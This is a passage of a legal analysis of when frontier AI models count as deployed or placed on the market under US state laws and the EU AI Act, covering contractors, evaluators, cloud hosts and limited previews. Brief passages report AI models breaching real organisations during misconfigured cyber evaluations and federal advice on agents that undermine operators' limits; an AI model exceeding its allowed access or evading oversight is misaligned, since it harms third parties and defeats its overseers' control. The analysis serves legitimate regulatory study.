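A minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so it is a third party on either reading. Microsoft reported a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI in October 2025, after OpenAI reorganised, and later investment may have reduced that share. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, so Microsoft probably does not control OpenAI. If OpenAI gave Microsoft's staff an unreleased frontier model for their own work, it would be deploying the model, however much Microsoft had invested.

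The state laws do not define "control", so it is not entirely clear whether an investor with a large stake has it. The Investment Company Act, a federal law on investment funds, presumes control above 25% of voting shares, but the state laws do not adopt that rule. Microsoft's 27% was its share of the whole company on a diluted basis, not its share of the votes, so it would not settle the question even under the federal rule. An investor with a smaller stake might have control if it could choose most of the directors.

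GPT-4 is a likely example of this kind of deployment. Microsoft built it into Bing before OpenAI announced the model. If today's state laws had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by the time Microsoft received the model, which must have been before Bing's first testers started. OpenAI could have delayed that deadline only by showing that Microsoft's early access was mainly for developing or evaluating GPT-4.

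### How companies define internal deployment

Companies and researchers usually call a developer's own use of a model "internal deployment", but they disagree about whose use counts as internal. According to Pistillo, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) defines the term as covering "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to access "exclusively for the developing organization", wording that could more easily include a subsidiary. A 2025 report by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, which Pistillo also quotes, describes internal models as open only to employees and "perhaps to a few external experts".

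One company may use "deploy" in two senses. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company "deployed several snapshots" of the model for provisional internal use. The card for its successor, Opus 4.7, describes substantial internal use "before deploying it". Only the second sense, which excludes internal use, matches the state laws.

A company's own definition of "deploy" determines what the promises in its framework cover, but it does not change the word's statutory meaning. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

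Suppose the developer of Model M promises in its framework that before "internal deployment", which it defines as Meta does, it will test every model for attempts to evade monitoring. It then gives Model M to 300 employees without running the test. It has not deployed the model under California law, but it has violated its framework and is liable for a penalty. The law does not specify whether this is one violation or 300, but one is the more natural count because the developer promised a single test.

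If the 300 people work for a subsidiary, the developer might argue that they are not its "personnel", so the promise does not apply. That defence would be risky, because the further outside the company these people are, the more likely they are to count as third parties. The developer might then avoid a penalty for breaking its framework but face one for failing to publish a transparency report.

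The word "exclusively" creates a different problem. If the developer also gives a single outside evaluator access, Model M is no longer available exclusively to personnel, so on a literal reading the promise to test before internal deployment no longer applies. Under the state laws' exception for evaluation, the evaluator's access is not deployment either, so the duty to publish would not apply, even though hundreds of employees were using the model. A court would probably reject this reading, but the developer can avoid the problem by writing its definition so that evaluators' access does not change a model's status.

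Developers can also rewrite their definitions. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need a regulator's approval. It could narrow "internal deployment" on 1 March and leave the old definition on its website until the end of the month. The old definition would mislead readers about which promises applied, and the developer could be liable for a misleading statement about its compliance unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

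Other laws may apply to these definitions too. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warned in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that published frameworks could fall under general California laws such as the False Advertising Law. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties, but local prosecutors, and in some cases people who have lost money, can enforce the False Advertising Law. These prosecutors or private plaintiffs would first have to show that a risk framework counts as advertising, which is easier if the developer quotes it in sales material.

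New York and, from 2028, Illinois also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. In Illinois, the annual auditor must describe any material deviations from the act's framework and disclosure requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An auditor assessing a promise like the one about Model M would have to decide whether a subsidiary's engineers are "personnel".

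## Contractors, outside evaluators and government safety institutes

Before Model M opened to customers on 1 March, paid workers ranked its answers, specialists tried to make it misbehave, and a government laboratory may have tested it for dangerous abilities. The developer employed none of these people, and most of them are third parties. Under the three state laws, the developer has therefore deployed M to those third parties unless it gave them access mainly to develop or evaluate M.

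### Four kinds of contractor

Illinois protects contractors and affiliates, as well as employees, from retaliation when they report safety concerns, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Lawmakers evidently expected contractors to see what happens inside a laboratory, but this protection does not make contractors insiders, since a law can protect outsiders too. The better test is whether a person works under the developer's direction and on its business, which is what makes employees insiders.

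Data labellers write example answers or rank the model's answers, and the developer uses the results in training. Red-teamers are paid testers who look for failures. Both usually work for an outside firm or for themselves, so they are third parties. The exception still covers them because they are developing or evaluating Model M itself. The definition sets no limit on numbers, so the exception could cover 2,000 labellers. Some labellers never get access to the model because the developer only sends them stored answers to compare. They have some of the model's output but cannot use the model.

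Engineers embedded in the developer's teams are harder to classify. Suppose an agency supplies an engineer who sits with the developer's staff, uses a company laptop and takes instructions from its managers. If her status depends only on who pays her, she is a third party. The exception would then cover her if her main job is to fix M's training code, but not if she joins the payments team and uses M to write billing software.

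The engineer is better viewed as an insider whichever team she joins. California's wage law supports this view, because it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring business can show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control and does work outside its usual business. That presumption does not apply to SB 53, but a California court would find the reasoning familiar. The argument is weaker if the engineer works from the agency's own office and divides her week among several clients.

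A firm that uses Model M to build a different model is a third party, and on the stronger, literal reading of the exception, the developer has deployed M to it. The clearest case is a firm that uses M's answers to train a smaller model for sale. A firm that builds a filter to block dangerous requests to M is a less clear case. The filter may be a separate model, but the firm is building it so that the developer can release M safely, and a court could fairly call that developing M. The same reasoning applies to a model that scores M's answers during training.

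A supplier doing ordinary office work is the easiest case. If an accountancy firm gets a login to Model M to prepare the developer's tax return, the firm is a third party and is neither developing nor evaluating the model. The developer has therefore deployed M, even if only one accountant uses it. Unlike the embedded engineer, the accountant decides how to do the work and answers to her own firm, which weakens any argument that she is the developer's agent and that her use is the developer's own. The developer could avoid deploying M by having its own staff run it and send her the results.

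A supplier may also use Model M without having a login. Suppose the developer answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices with an assistant that runs on M. On a literal reading, a supplier's clerk who types in a question is a third party using M. The developer would argue that it is using M to handle its own correspondence. That argument is good if the assistant discusses only invoices, but poor if it will also help the clerk with her own work.

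| Contractor | Third party? | Does the exception hold? | Has the developer deployed M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers and red-teamers working on M | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineers embedded in the developer's teams | Probably not | Matters only if they are third parties, and then depends on their main task | Probably not |
| Firm using M to build a different model | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Supplier using M for office work | Yes | No | Yes |

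### Evaluation for the developer, for the public and for a customer

The exception covers access for "evaluating the frontier model" without specifying whom the evaluation must be for. The simplest case is a testing firm that the developer hires and that reports only to the developer.

Some evaluators work mainly for the public or for a government. Scale AI, a company that also sells training data to AI developers, built a chemistry test with the US government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions, and Scale has run it on roughly 30 frontier models. If Scale had tested Model M in January, the exception would have covered Scale's access even if the developer had no use for the score. The developer might have agreed mainly to improve its reputation, but it would still have needed the evaluation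 to do that.

A journalist who gets Model M a week early to write a review is evaluating it in the ordinary sense, and the definition doesn't limit evaluation to safety. But developers usually give reviewers early access for publicity, and if that is the primary purpose, the exception doesn't apply and the developer must publish its transparency report before the journalist gets access.

The wording is hardest to apply to customers' trials. Suppose a bank gets Model M free for two weeks, runs it on old loan files and then decides whether to buy. The bank is evaluating M, and the developer could reasonably rely on the plain meaning of "evaluating". But the developer's aim is to win a customer. If a buyer's assessment were enough, every free trial would be exempt, and a developer could offer M to thousands of companies for a month without publishing anything. "Evaluating" also appears next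 to "developing", which suggests that it means work on the model itself rather than deciding whether to buy it.

An ordinary sales trial is probably deployment. The bank's trial comes closer to the exception if it uses only old files, follows a test plan and gives the developer's engineers a report they need. If bank staff use M to decide on new loan applications during the trial, the exception almost certainly does not apply.

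### How METR and the government institutes get access

METR, the non-profit that compared companies' internal models with public ones, tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) discloses that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

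Such an arrangement easily fits the state exception because nobody is buying the model and METR wants access only to test it. OpenAI's right to approve the text limits what the public learns but does not change the purpose of the access. An evaluator can also learn about an internal model without using it. If the developer of Model M gives METR only documents and test results, the developer has not made the model available.

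Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including unfinished versions, and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI used the reports to strengthen its systems. The institute was therefore evaluating the product and helping to develop it, and the exception covers both activities.

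The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that CAISI can measure a model's capabilities. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

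The agreements also provide for "targeted research", information-sharing and testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part. Illinois's exception includes "researching", so it would clearly cover an agency's study of how Model M works, even if the study didn't measure the model's abilities or risks. In California and New York, the developer would have to argue that the study was part of a wider evaluation, as most of CAISI's work probably is.

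### Whether a government institute is a third party

For testing alone, the answer rarely affects deployment, because the exception covers the institute's access either way.

New York's definition of "person" ends with "nongovernmental" organisations, which gives a developer some basis for arguing that no government body is a third party. But the same act requires a large developer's transparency report to cover the involvement of "third-party evaluators", according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance. If government institutes were not third parties, a developer could omit the British institute's tests from that part of its report. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that, since those tests may be among the most thorough that anyone outside the company has run.

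The question matters more when a government uses a model for its own work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for federal testing. It separately tells officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A hospital that uses Model M to find weaknesses in its own network is not evaluating M, so the developer would have deployed the model to it. A federal agency doing the same is probably a third party too.

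### What the federal testing programme calls early access

The June order set up a voluntary testing programme for models with advanced hacking abilities ("covered frontier models"). The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The order doesn't set a compute threshold, so a covered frontier model doesn't have to be a frontier model under the state laws.

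The order calls the government's testing "access". A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to "release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too. The order does not use "deploy" for any of these steps, although the section's heading is "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

NIST calls CAISI's tests "pre-deployment evaluations" and says they take place before models are "publicly available", so it uses "deployment" to mean public release. Under the state laws, deployment can happen earlier, when the first outside company gets the model for its own work.

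Suppose a developer plans to release Model M to ten trusted companies on 15 February, for use on their own networks, and to the public on 1 March. Under the order, government access could begin on 16 January. California's transparency report would be due by 15 February, assuming the ten companies' access is not mainly for evaluating M. A government test on 20 February would still be a "pre-deployment evaluation" as NIST uses the term, even though the developer would already have deployed M under California law.

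The public has not seen the programme's detailed terms, which could show how far the government may use the models it receives. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised the framework. The White House had still not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

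The terms matter because the NSA also gathers intelligence and defends government networks. If the agency may only test Model M, the exception applies. If it may also use M for its own operations during the 30 days, the primary purpose becomes harder to establish, and neither a state attorney general nor the public can check it. The order allows for limits on "use" in the agreements with developers but does not specify them.

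The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the programme for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposed using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as outside assessors. These centres are not government departments, so the word "nongovernmental" in New York's definition of a person would not exclude them. They would be third parties, and the exception would cover their access if they only assessed the model.

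### Free access for evaluators under EU law

In January the developer lets a non-profit laboratory in Berlin test Model M free of charge. Under the AI Act, the developer has placed M on the Union market if this access is supply on that market "in the course of a commercial activity". Charging no fee does not exempt the developer, because the definition expressly includes free supply. Giving access to METR in California or the AI Security Institute in Britain is not supply on the Union market, because both are outside the Union.

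One could reasonably argue that the Berlin laboratory's access is commercial. The developer is a company that wants M tested because it intends to sell M. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity broadly, so that could be enough.

The guide also lists factors, quoted by Pistillo, for deciding when a non-profit organisation's supply is commercial: how regular the supplies are, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. These factors are useful for assessing companies too. A developer that sends every new model to the same laboratory supplies it regularly, which points towards commercial activity. But the model is unfinished, and the developer intends to learn about its faults rather than gain a user, so on balance the factors weigh against treating the supply as commercial.

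A 2024 EU directive on liability for defective products offers another comparison. Under a recital that Pistillo cites, software can count as commercially supplied if the supplier receives personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Berlin laboratory gives the developer its findings in return, and the developer uses them mainly to make M safer. The comparison is imperfect because findings are not personal data and the recital concerns free and open-source software.

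Article 2(8) gives the developer a stronger argument, because it exempts testing that takes place before a model is placed on the market. The better view is that giving the laboratory free access to Model M only for testing does not place M on the market. An opponent could argue that this access might itself place M on the market and so end the exemption. But then Article 2(8) would never protect testing by an outsider in the Union, and the article does not limit testing to the developer's own staff. The same reasoning covers labellers and red-teamers in Dublin, but not the accountant who uses M for ordinary work.

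Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines for AI systems as testing for their intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 2(8) is therefore a weak defence for a customer's trial on live work. If the bank testing M were in Frankfurt, the free trial would probably count as commercial supply, because the developer hopes to sell to the bank.

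Government testing can also be compulsory in the EU. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Providing that access is hard to describe as commercial activity, because the law requires it.

### The Code of Practice on external evaluators

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They may also skip it if they searched early and found no suitable evaluators, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

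Signatories use the results to decide what to do with the model. According to Pistillo, they must judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before they develop it further, make it available or use it. If giving an evaluator access counted as making the model available, a signatory would have to judge the risks acceptable before it had the evaluator's results. The Commission has approved the Code as an adequate way to comply, so it could hardly treat the outside testing that the Code requires as placing the model on the market.

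Signatories separately promise that, after release, they will give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market and to versions with the fewest safeguards, and will not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The model is already on the Union market by then, so this access does not affect when the provider's duties began.

### Harm during evaluations in 2026

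An evaluation can still cause harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and reports that software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had revealed a fourth incident.

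The harm had little to do with deployment, and this is clearest for the internal model. If only Anthropic's staff and its evaluators could use that model, Anthropic had not deployed it under California law. This is true whether an outside firm or Anthropic's own team ran the test, because the exception covers the firm and the team is not a third party. Nor had anyone made a model available to the organisations that the models broke into, since those organisations had not agreed to use them.

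California's incident-reporting rules probably did not apply. Nothing in the Anadolu account suggests that anyone was hurt or that the harm came near the level of a catastrophic risk. The definitions on CounselStack set that level at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The rule on models that deceive their developers does not require such harm, but a model that breaks into the wrong computer because someone set up the test badly may not have deceived anyone.

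Other laws offer limited help. The June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, which is absent when a break-in results from a misconfigured test. The victims could sue for negligence if they learned what had happened and who was responsible.

Federal agencies have since issued voluntary advice on this kind of accident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* described ten practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' limits during training or evaluation. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that the developer has contained an agent before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The advice applies to evaluations whether or not the developer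 has deployed the model, so it fits these accidents better than the state definitions do.

### The case for keeping evaluation exempt

A lawmaker might respond to these incidents by removing the exception, so that giving an outside evaluator access would count as deployment. That would probably reduce testing without making it safer. In the United States, developers generally decide whether to let outsiders test an unreleased model. If a developer had to publish a report on Model M before an evaluator could begin, it could avoid the duty by testing M only with its own staff, or by waiting until release. Developers already worry about revealing unreleased models, and by publishing the report they would reveal M's existence to competitors. Nobody has measured how many evaluations this would prevent.

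The report would also be less useful, because a developer cannot describe the results of tests that have not started. The developer would have to publish an incomplete report in January and might never have to update it, unless it later modified the model substantially.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded in a Carnegie Endowment study that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The state depends on outside testing to check what companies claim about their models, so a rule that discouraged such testing would work against the purpose of SB 53.

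The best objection to the exception is that it lets an evaluator run a dangerous model with no public report and little oversight. The Anthropic incidents make this a serious concern, but a transparency report would not have prevented them, because a misconfigured test is just as dangerous after the developer has published a system card. Legislators could instead require developers and evaluators to isolate hacking tests from real networks, and to report any breach of an outside organisation, even if it caused no injury. A large developer can already bind itself to isolate its tests by including that requirement in its published framework.

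Such rules would make testing somewhat more expensive, but accidents also cause harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. A requirement to contain tests properly might therefore increase outside evaluation over time, if it were simple enough for small non-profit evaluators to meet.

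## Cloud partners and limited previews

Few developers own all the computers they need, and many companies prefer to buy AI through the cloud company that already runs their other software. A cloud company may therefore hold a copy of Model M weeks before any customer can use it. The first customers to get access are often a small group the developer has picked. Either arrangement can start the deployment duties well before the public launch.

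### Renting machines, hosting the model and using it

Sometimes a developer runs M itself on machines rented from a cloud company. The cloud company is a third party, and its equipment copies the weights, for instance when an automatic backup writes them to a second disk. But to "deploy" a model means making it available to a third party *for* copying, and here the cloud company copies files on the developer's behalf and may not use them itself. If a backup counted as deployment, every developer that trains on rented machines would deploy its model on the day it first saved a version, and the state laws' separate rules on internal use and unreleased weights would cover very little.

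The contract and the technical controls could change this result. If the developer holds the encryption keys, the cloud company has only encrypted files it cannot read. If the contract lets the cloud company's engineers run M for their own purposes, the developer has made M available to them, even if none of them has used it.

Hosting is a different arrangement, in which the cloud company holds the weights so that it can serve the developer's customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), OpenAI's model runs on Bedrock's own inference engine, the software that passes requests to a model and returns its answers. A host copies the weights onto as many machines as demand requires and combines the model with its own software. Copying and combining are two of the four purposes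 in the state definition, and the host is neither developing nor evaluating the model. On a literal reading, the developer deploys M when it hands over the weights for hosting, even if the first customer cannot log in for another two months.

The developer could argue that a host is only its agent, doing what the developer would otherwise do on its own machines. That argument worked for an engineer embedded in the developer's team, but it is weaker for a large cloud company, which has its own customers and sells access on its own terms. A better argument is the practical one that a public report on a model nobody outside the two companies can use yet would help few readers, so a court might treat the set-up period as preparation and date deployment from the first customer. The text still favours the earlier date. A developer that wants to avoid the question can have its own engineers install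 the model and keep the keys until launch.

Some hosts also train frontier models. Google, for example, develops Gemini and sells access to Anthropic's Claude models. A frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. This duty probably does not cover a model that another company trained, because a large developer's report must summarise its own risk assessments, and a host will usually have done none for such a model. But the wording does not expressly limit the duty to models the developer trained, so a literal reading could require Google to report on one of Anthropic's models.

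The last arrangement is the easiest to classify. If the cloud company builds M into its own search engine or gives M to its own programmers, the company is a third party using the model, so the developer has deployed M. This is true even if the cloud company owns a minority stake in the developer.

| What the cloud company does | "Use" | "Copying" | Has the developer deployed M? |
|---|---|---|---|
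| Rents out machines on which the developer runs M | No | Only on the developer's behalf | Probably not |
| Holds the weights to serve the developer's customers | Arguably, since it runs M for others | Yes | Probably, from the day it gets the weights |
| Uses M in its own products or work | Yes | Often | Yes, from the day it gets access |

When one company does all of these things with the same model, the developer has to treat the model as deployed from the earliest arrangement that counts as deployment.

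### Cloud supply and intermediaries in the EU

Two of the Commission's nine examples of market placement fit cloud arrangements. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union through a cloud computing service or by copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. Installing M in a Madrid bank's data centre has the same legal effect as giving the bank access to M through a cloud. Renting machines in Frankfurt fits neither example, because the developer is then the customer and has not supplied M to anyone.

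Paragraph 57 of the guidelines fits a European host better. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer first makes it available to a "downstream actor" on the Union market, and treats the developer as the provider. On this view, if a German cloud company receives M's weights on 1 March so that it can sell access from May, M is already on the Union market in March.

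Paragraph 58 deals with models that reach Europe indirectly. Suppose an American software company gets a general-purpose model in the United States, builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the Union market once the program is, and the model's developer is normally its provider even if the developer has never dealt with a European customer. The aim is for every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act.

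That paragraph covers companies that build a model into an AI system, and a cloud company that only resells access to M has not obviously done so. But the example about cloud services already applies if French customers can buy that access. The developer probably remains the provider, as in the Commission's similar example of a developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company.

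### Excluding the Union market

Under paragraph 59, a developer can avoid responsibility for indirect supply if it has excluded the model's distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in systems intended for that market. If the American software company sells its program in France anyway, it becomes M's provider. It would then have to document a model it did not train, summarise training data it has never seen and assess the model's systemic risks. It could hardly do any of this without the developer's help, so it has a good reason to respect the restriction.

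The legal basis for shifting the duties is doubtful. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and a company that licenses a finished model has done neither. If a court rejected paragraph 59 on that ground, people in the Union could be using a model that has no provider, which the Commission was trying to prevent. The developer's position is more secure, because a developer that forbade both distribution and use in the Union has not obviously supplied its model to that market.

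The Commission does not list what makes an exclusion clear. At a minimum, the contract should name the Union, cover products that customers build elsewhere and sell in the Union, and bind any reseller to the same terms. Refusing accounts with European billing addresses would support the exclusion. Having no plans for a European launch would not be enough. A developer would also find it hard to rely on its contract if it knew a reseller was serving French customers and did nothing about it.

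Server location is weak evidence either way. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a technical page for customers, lists only Northern Virginia and Melbourne as hosting regions for the model. A company in Lyon can still send requests to Virginia unless AWS or the developer blocks them.

### Small, selected and unpaid groups

Developers may limit early access because they want to find faults, give defenders time to repair software before attackers get similar tools, or keep demand within their computing capacity. But neither the state nor the European definition depends on price or the number of recipients, so a free preview for one company can meet both.

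Supplying a model to a closed group can arguably count as placing it on the market, even though the word "market" could suggest an offer to buyers in general. Manufacturers often build a machine for a single buyer, and EU product law still applies to it. The Commission's example of a copy on a customer's own infrastructure also requires only one customer. The word "first" in the definition of market placement points to the start of supply, however small.

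A preview can qualify as evaluation if the recipients are mainly there to test the model. As with customers' trials, the contract, the test plan and the actual use are the best evidence. A preview looks like evaluation if the developer would be satisfied once it knew where M fails. But if the preview succeeds only when the recipients have finished some work of their own, they are using M, even if they fill in a feedback form at the end.

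Previews of models with hacking skills are easy to misclassify because security staff call much of their ordinary work "testing." But like the hospital checking its own network, a bank that uses M to probe its own payment system is testing the system rather than M, even if it also learns something about M.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of the risk that it might damage the company's systems. On 7 April the company announced the model and a programme whose stated purpose was to find and fix weaknesses in the participants' own systems and in open-source software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners in the programme, including AWS, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical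 software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. They could access the model through Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. All three cloud companies both hosted and used the model. AWS published *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's announcement.

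Assuming the model used more than 10^26 operations in training, Anthropic had deployed it as California law defines the term. The participants were using the model to examine software, not evaluating the model itself. Anthropic promised to report what it had learned within 90 days, but the report was to cover vulnerabilities and repairs as well as lessons from the work. The published terms also look like terms of supply. Anthropic had set a price in advance, and AWS lists an end date for the model no earlier than 7 April 2027, a year after launch.

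Britain's AI Security Institute also had access to Mythos, but to evaluate it, so its access was not deployment. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that Mythos was the only model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

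It is harder to establish when the model was deployed than whether it was. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". If they were doing ordinary defensive work then, California's transparency report was due when they started, probably in March. Fortune first reported the model's existence that month after a data leak, according to its article *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), so Anthropic had probably published little or nothing about it by then. Anthropic could argue that the early weeks were mainly a test of what the model could do and that regular use began with the announcement. The contracts and usage logs would show which account is right.

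Anthropic's descriptions of the preview are inconsistent. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote both that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners" and that "the model has not been released". It used "deploying" to mean starting widespread internal use, as engineers do. In a separate risk report, Anthropic described the recipients as "certain customers" in a limited-release research preview. None of these passages applies the statutory definition.

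The system card's contents are better evidence of how Anthropic saw its duties. The card includes a means of contact, the model's languages and type of output, its intended use and restrictions on that use, the role of outside testers, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. California requires nearly all of this in a transparency report. Anthropic noted that it had never before published a card for a model it was not making generally available. It may have published this one only because of its own policies or public interest in the model. But the card suggests that the company at least did not want to rely on the argument that a limited preview is not deployment.

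European organisations were largely left out at first. On 17 April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). He cited the Code of Practice, under which Anthropic had promised to assess risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe. His remarks imply that the Commission did not consider Mythos Preview to be on the Union market, but a spokesman's answer to reporters is not a legal decision.

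*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that the Commission had sought access to the model for weeks without success. European banks, software companies and governments could not use it to test their defences either. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* contrasted this with Britain, which was already running its own tests.

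A preview that leaves out European organisations can still reach the Union market. Several Glasswing partners employ engineers in Europe, and Anthropic's announcement put no geographical limit on which of a partner's staff could use the model. If a partner's team in Dublin used it, the Commission could have asked whether Anthropic had supplied the model for use in the Union. A contract term barring such use would have been good evidence that it had not.

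CMS thought it was unclear whether the EU had any authority over Mythos at that stage. It suggested that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for research and testing before market placement, because Glasswing was probably not testing in real-world conditions. That argument looks weak because the partners were mainly using the model to search real software for flaws, as Anthropic intended, rather than testing it. Anthropic's better argument was that it had not supplied the model on the Union market.

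Access widened from June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cited unnamed people as saying that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. If ENISA only tested Mythos, the testing exemption could apply. If it used Mythos to protect its own network, this would look much more like ordinary supply, although Anthropic could still argue that free access for a public agency is not commercial. On 9 June Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the general public and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had the preview.

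Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Glasswing also added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 and later restored access for some American organisations with the US government's approval. Restoring the same version would not require a second transparency report in California. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move from the preview into one tier of a permanent programme to which security teams can apply.

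### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra took days instead of months. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first offered the model on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers using the API were to follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting early access to businesses so they could address vulnerabilities. Microsoft began its own limited rollout of Astra the same day, and AWS made the model generally available to its customers on 8 September.

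Under California law, OpenAI had deployed Astra by 3 September, because the first organisations had received it by then for their own security work. Its transparency report was due by that date, not when ordinary subscribers got access. The duty may have arisen slightly earlier, because Microsoft probably needed the model before 3 September to serve customers that day. If OpenAI gave Microsoft the weights for that purpose, the hand-over was itself deployment on the literal reading of "copying".

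OpenAI left clearer evidence of how it applies the European test. In the Commission's template for the public training-data summary, providers state when they placed the model on the Union market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, gives this date as 3 September, the first day of the limited rollout.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that OpenAI did not think it could wait for general availability. OpenAI prepared the document the day before launch and may simply have entered the launch date. The summary names no recipients, so it does not show that the first group included a European organisation. Under the text of the Act, the date is right if OpenAI offered Astra to at least one organisation in the Union that day.

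OpenAI Ireland Ltd is the provider named in the summary, although OpenAI trained Astra in Texas. An Irish provider needs no separate representative in the EU. Anthropic likewise names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area. Both arrangements fit the Commission's example of a company that has another company develop a model and then places it on the market itself.

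Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable date for Mythos Preview. In a personal blog post, *EU AI Act training transparency*, Maynard wrote that Anthropic had not filed the standard summary for any of its models, including Fable 5, and had instead described its training data in model cards. He could have missed a filing, but if he was right, the lack of a summary for Mythos Preview would be consistent with the view that the model was not on the EU market in April.

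### Model M from March to July 2027

Suppose the developer of Model M follows a slower plan than in the original example. Only its San Francisco staff use M in January and February 2027. On 1 March the developer gives the weights to an American cloud company, which starts building a hosted service in Virginia. On 3 May the service opens to 40 selected companies, which may use M for free to look for flaws in their own software. The 40 include companies in California, New York and Illinois, and six in the EU. From 1 July anyone can buy access, in Europe as well as the United States.

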